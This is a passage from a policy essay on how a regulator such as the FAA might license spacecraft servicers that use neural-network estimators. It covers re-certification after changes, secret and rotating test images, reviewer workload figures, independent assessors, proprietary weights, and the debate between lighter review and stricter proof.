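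| A new client or wider operating domain | The hazard analysis, the image collection and everything that depends on them | Full |
| Any change to the filter, the backup or the rangefinder | All tests and proofs of the protection, and the search for shared causes | Full |

The lunar paper treats changes in a robot's surroundings similarly. If a second rover arrives, the first may need new certification for driving but perhaps not for using its arm, so some of the earlier evidence still counts. Likewise, much of the evidence for the estimator becomes obsolete when the client changes, but tests of a single thruster remain valid.

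Nobody can tell from the new weights how retraining has changed a model's behavior, so tests have to determine whether the change affects safety. According to the lunar paper, the self-driving car company Waymo tests each new software release in simulation and in a fixed set of difficult situations on a test track before using it on public roads.

The fixed tests become less useful each time the company uses them, because it can keep retraining the model until a version passes by luck. The independent assessor should therefore keep some test images secret, replace them regularly and count every attempt.

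### What a regulator has the capacity to check

Staged licences and repeat reviews take staff time. The Vanguard USA, citing one of the FAA's October proposals, reports that six modifications to one launch licence took 10,747 hours of agency time over a year, while 13 modifications to another took 6,846. That is about 1,790 hours per modification for the first licence, roughly a working year for one person, and 530 for the second.

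The FAA received 179 requests for modifications over five years, but only 17 new applications. At about 35 a year, modifications would occupy between 10 and 35 full-time staff if the two licences mark the ends of the normal range. They may not, since an agency that wants to show how much work its rules create has reason to pick time-consuming examples. The figures also cover every kind of change to a launch licence and don't separate out the time spent on software. Still, they suggest that a regulator would need to plan for the work before treating each retrained network as a routine modification.

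It is unclear how quickly that work will grow. The U.S. Department of Transportation expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. The FAA, part of the department, forecasts 507 a year by 2036, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. It authorised 204 in fiscal 2025. AVweb reports that the FAA is hiring for its licensing office, but if it plans for 507 operations and there are 10,000, it will be badly short of staff. One licence can cover many launches, so the number of reviews may grow more slowly than either forecast.

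#### Independent assessors

Few licensing bodies will employ people who can assess rendered images, neural network verifiers and spacecraft dynamics. They can hire independent assessors, but the few specialists available often work for the companies that need assessing. The licensing body should choose the assessor and set the questions, even if the applicant pays. It should also exclude anyone who advised on the design, and get the report directly from the assessor so that the applicant can't edit it first.

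The licensing body has to make the decision itself, even when it relies on a specialist assessor. The assessor may conclude that the simulator predicts closing speed to within 2 centimetres per second. The licensing body then has to judge, on the public's behalf, whether the remaining risk to other satellites is acceptable, and be able to explain that judgement.

#### Proprietary models

If a company refuses to hand over its weights or training images because competitors could copy them, the assessor can still test the estimator. The assessor confirms the network's hash and supplies new images. The company runs the network on its own computer and returns the estimates before it learns the correct answers. This test measures how the network performs on those images without revealing how it works.

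Proofs are harder to keep confidential, because the assessor needs the weights to check that a proof is about the right network. The assessor could do this check on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. If the company bought the network and the supplier won't allow that, the licensing body should give the proof no credit. It might still grant the licence if the filter and backup could protect the client from any command the network issued.

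### Lighter review or stricter proof

Lighter review has strong support in the space industry. In its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, whose members come from industry and government, complains of late and inconsistent feedback, excessive paperwork and demands for evidence before applicants can reasonably have it. *Cleared For Takeoff* reports that several organisations and individuals who commented on the FAA's October proposals also generally supported simpler rules.

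Slow review harms safety too, because engineers who spend hours reformatting documents have less time to compare the simulator with real hardware. The committee also calls incremental approvals "essentially impossible" under current practice. Without them, an operator has to seek approval for everything at once, which makes it harder to use the staged approach that suits learned software best. The committee proposes guidance on incremental review and a named official to settle technical disputes, both of which would help an applicant with an unusual kind of evidence.

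Supporters of stricter proof can point out that the servicer's operator would keep the profits while other satellite owners shared the risk of debris, and nobody can recall debris after a mistake. Learned controllers also have a very short record in orbit, so a regulator can't rely on experience to catch what its review missed. The aviation magazine Flying reports criticism of the FAA both for slow reviews and for being too permissive about safety.

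Two of the committee's recommendations apply directly to learned software. One is that the FAA should scrutinise a system's safety programme according to the system's complexity. Complexity is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a neural network needs, because its program may be a short loop of arithmetic. The severity of the hazard and how much control the software has are better measures.

The committee also wants operators to be able to set the criticality of software "in light of mitigations", if the FAA keeps section 450.141 at all. The principle is reasonable, and the military standard's control categories already work similarly. A good backup should reduce the evidence the company needs about its networks. But the backup then needs the strictest review, including the search for shared causes of failure, because the networks' lower rating depends on it. The European rule that a safeguard's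 software takes on the highest criticality has the same effect. Dropping section 450.141 without a replacement would remove the American rule that comes closest to requiring this kind of review.

For the servicer, this would mean accepting measured error rates for the networks instead of a complete proof, but requiring thorough evidence that the filter, the backup and the rangefinder work independently. That is less work for the company than proving the whole approach safe, and it lets the regulator spend its limited hours on components that people can understand.

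Lighter review before flight also makes reports from flight more important. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee recommends narrowing post-flight reports and relying more on approved processes to reduce continuing reviews. For a rocket with a long record and unchanged software, that may save work with little drawback. A servicer with newly trained networks needs fuller post-flight reports and more continuing review, at least until its early approaches have shown whether the simulator's predictions were right.
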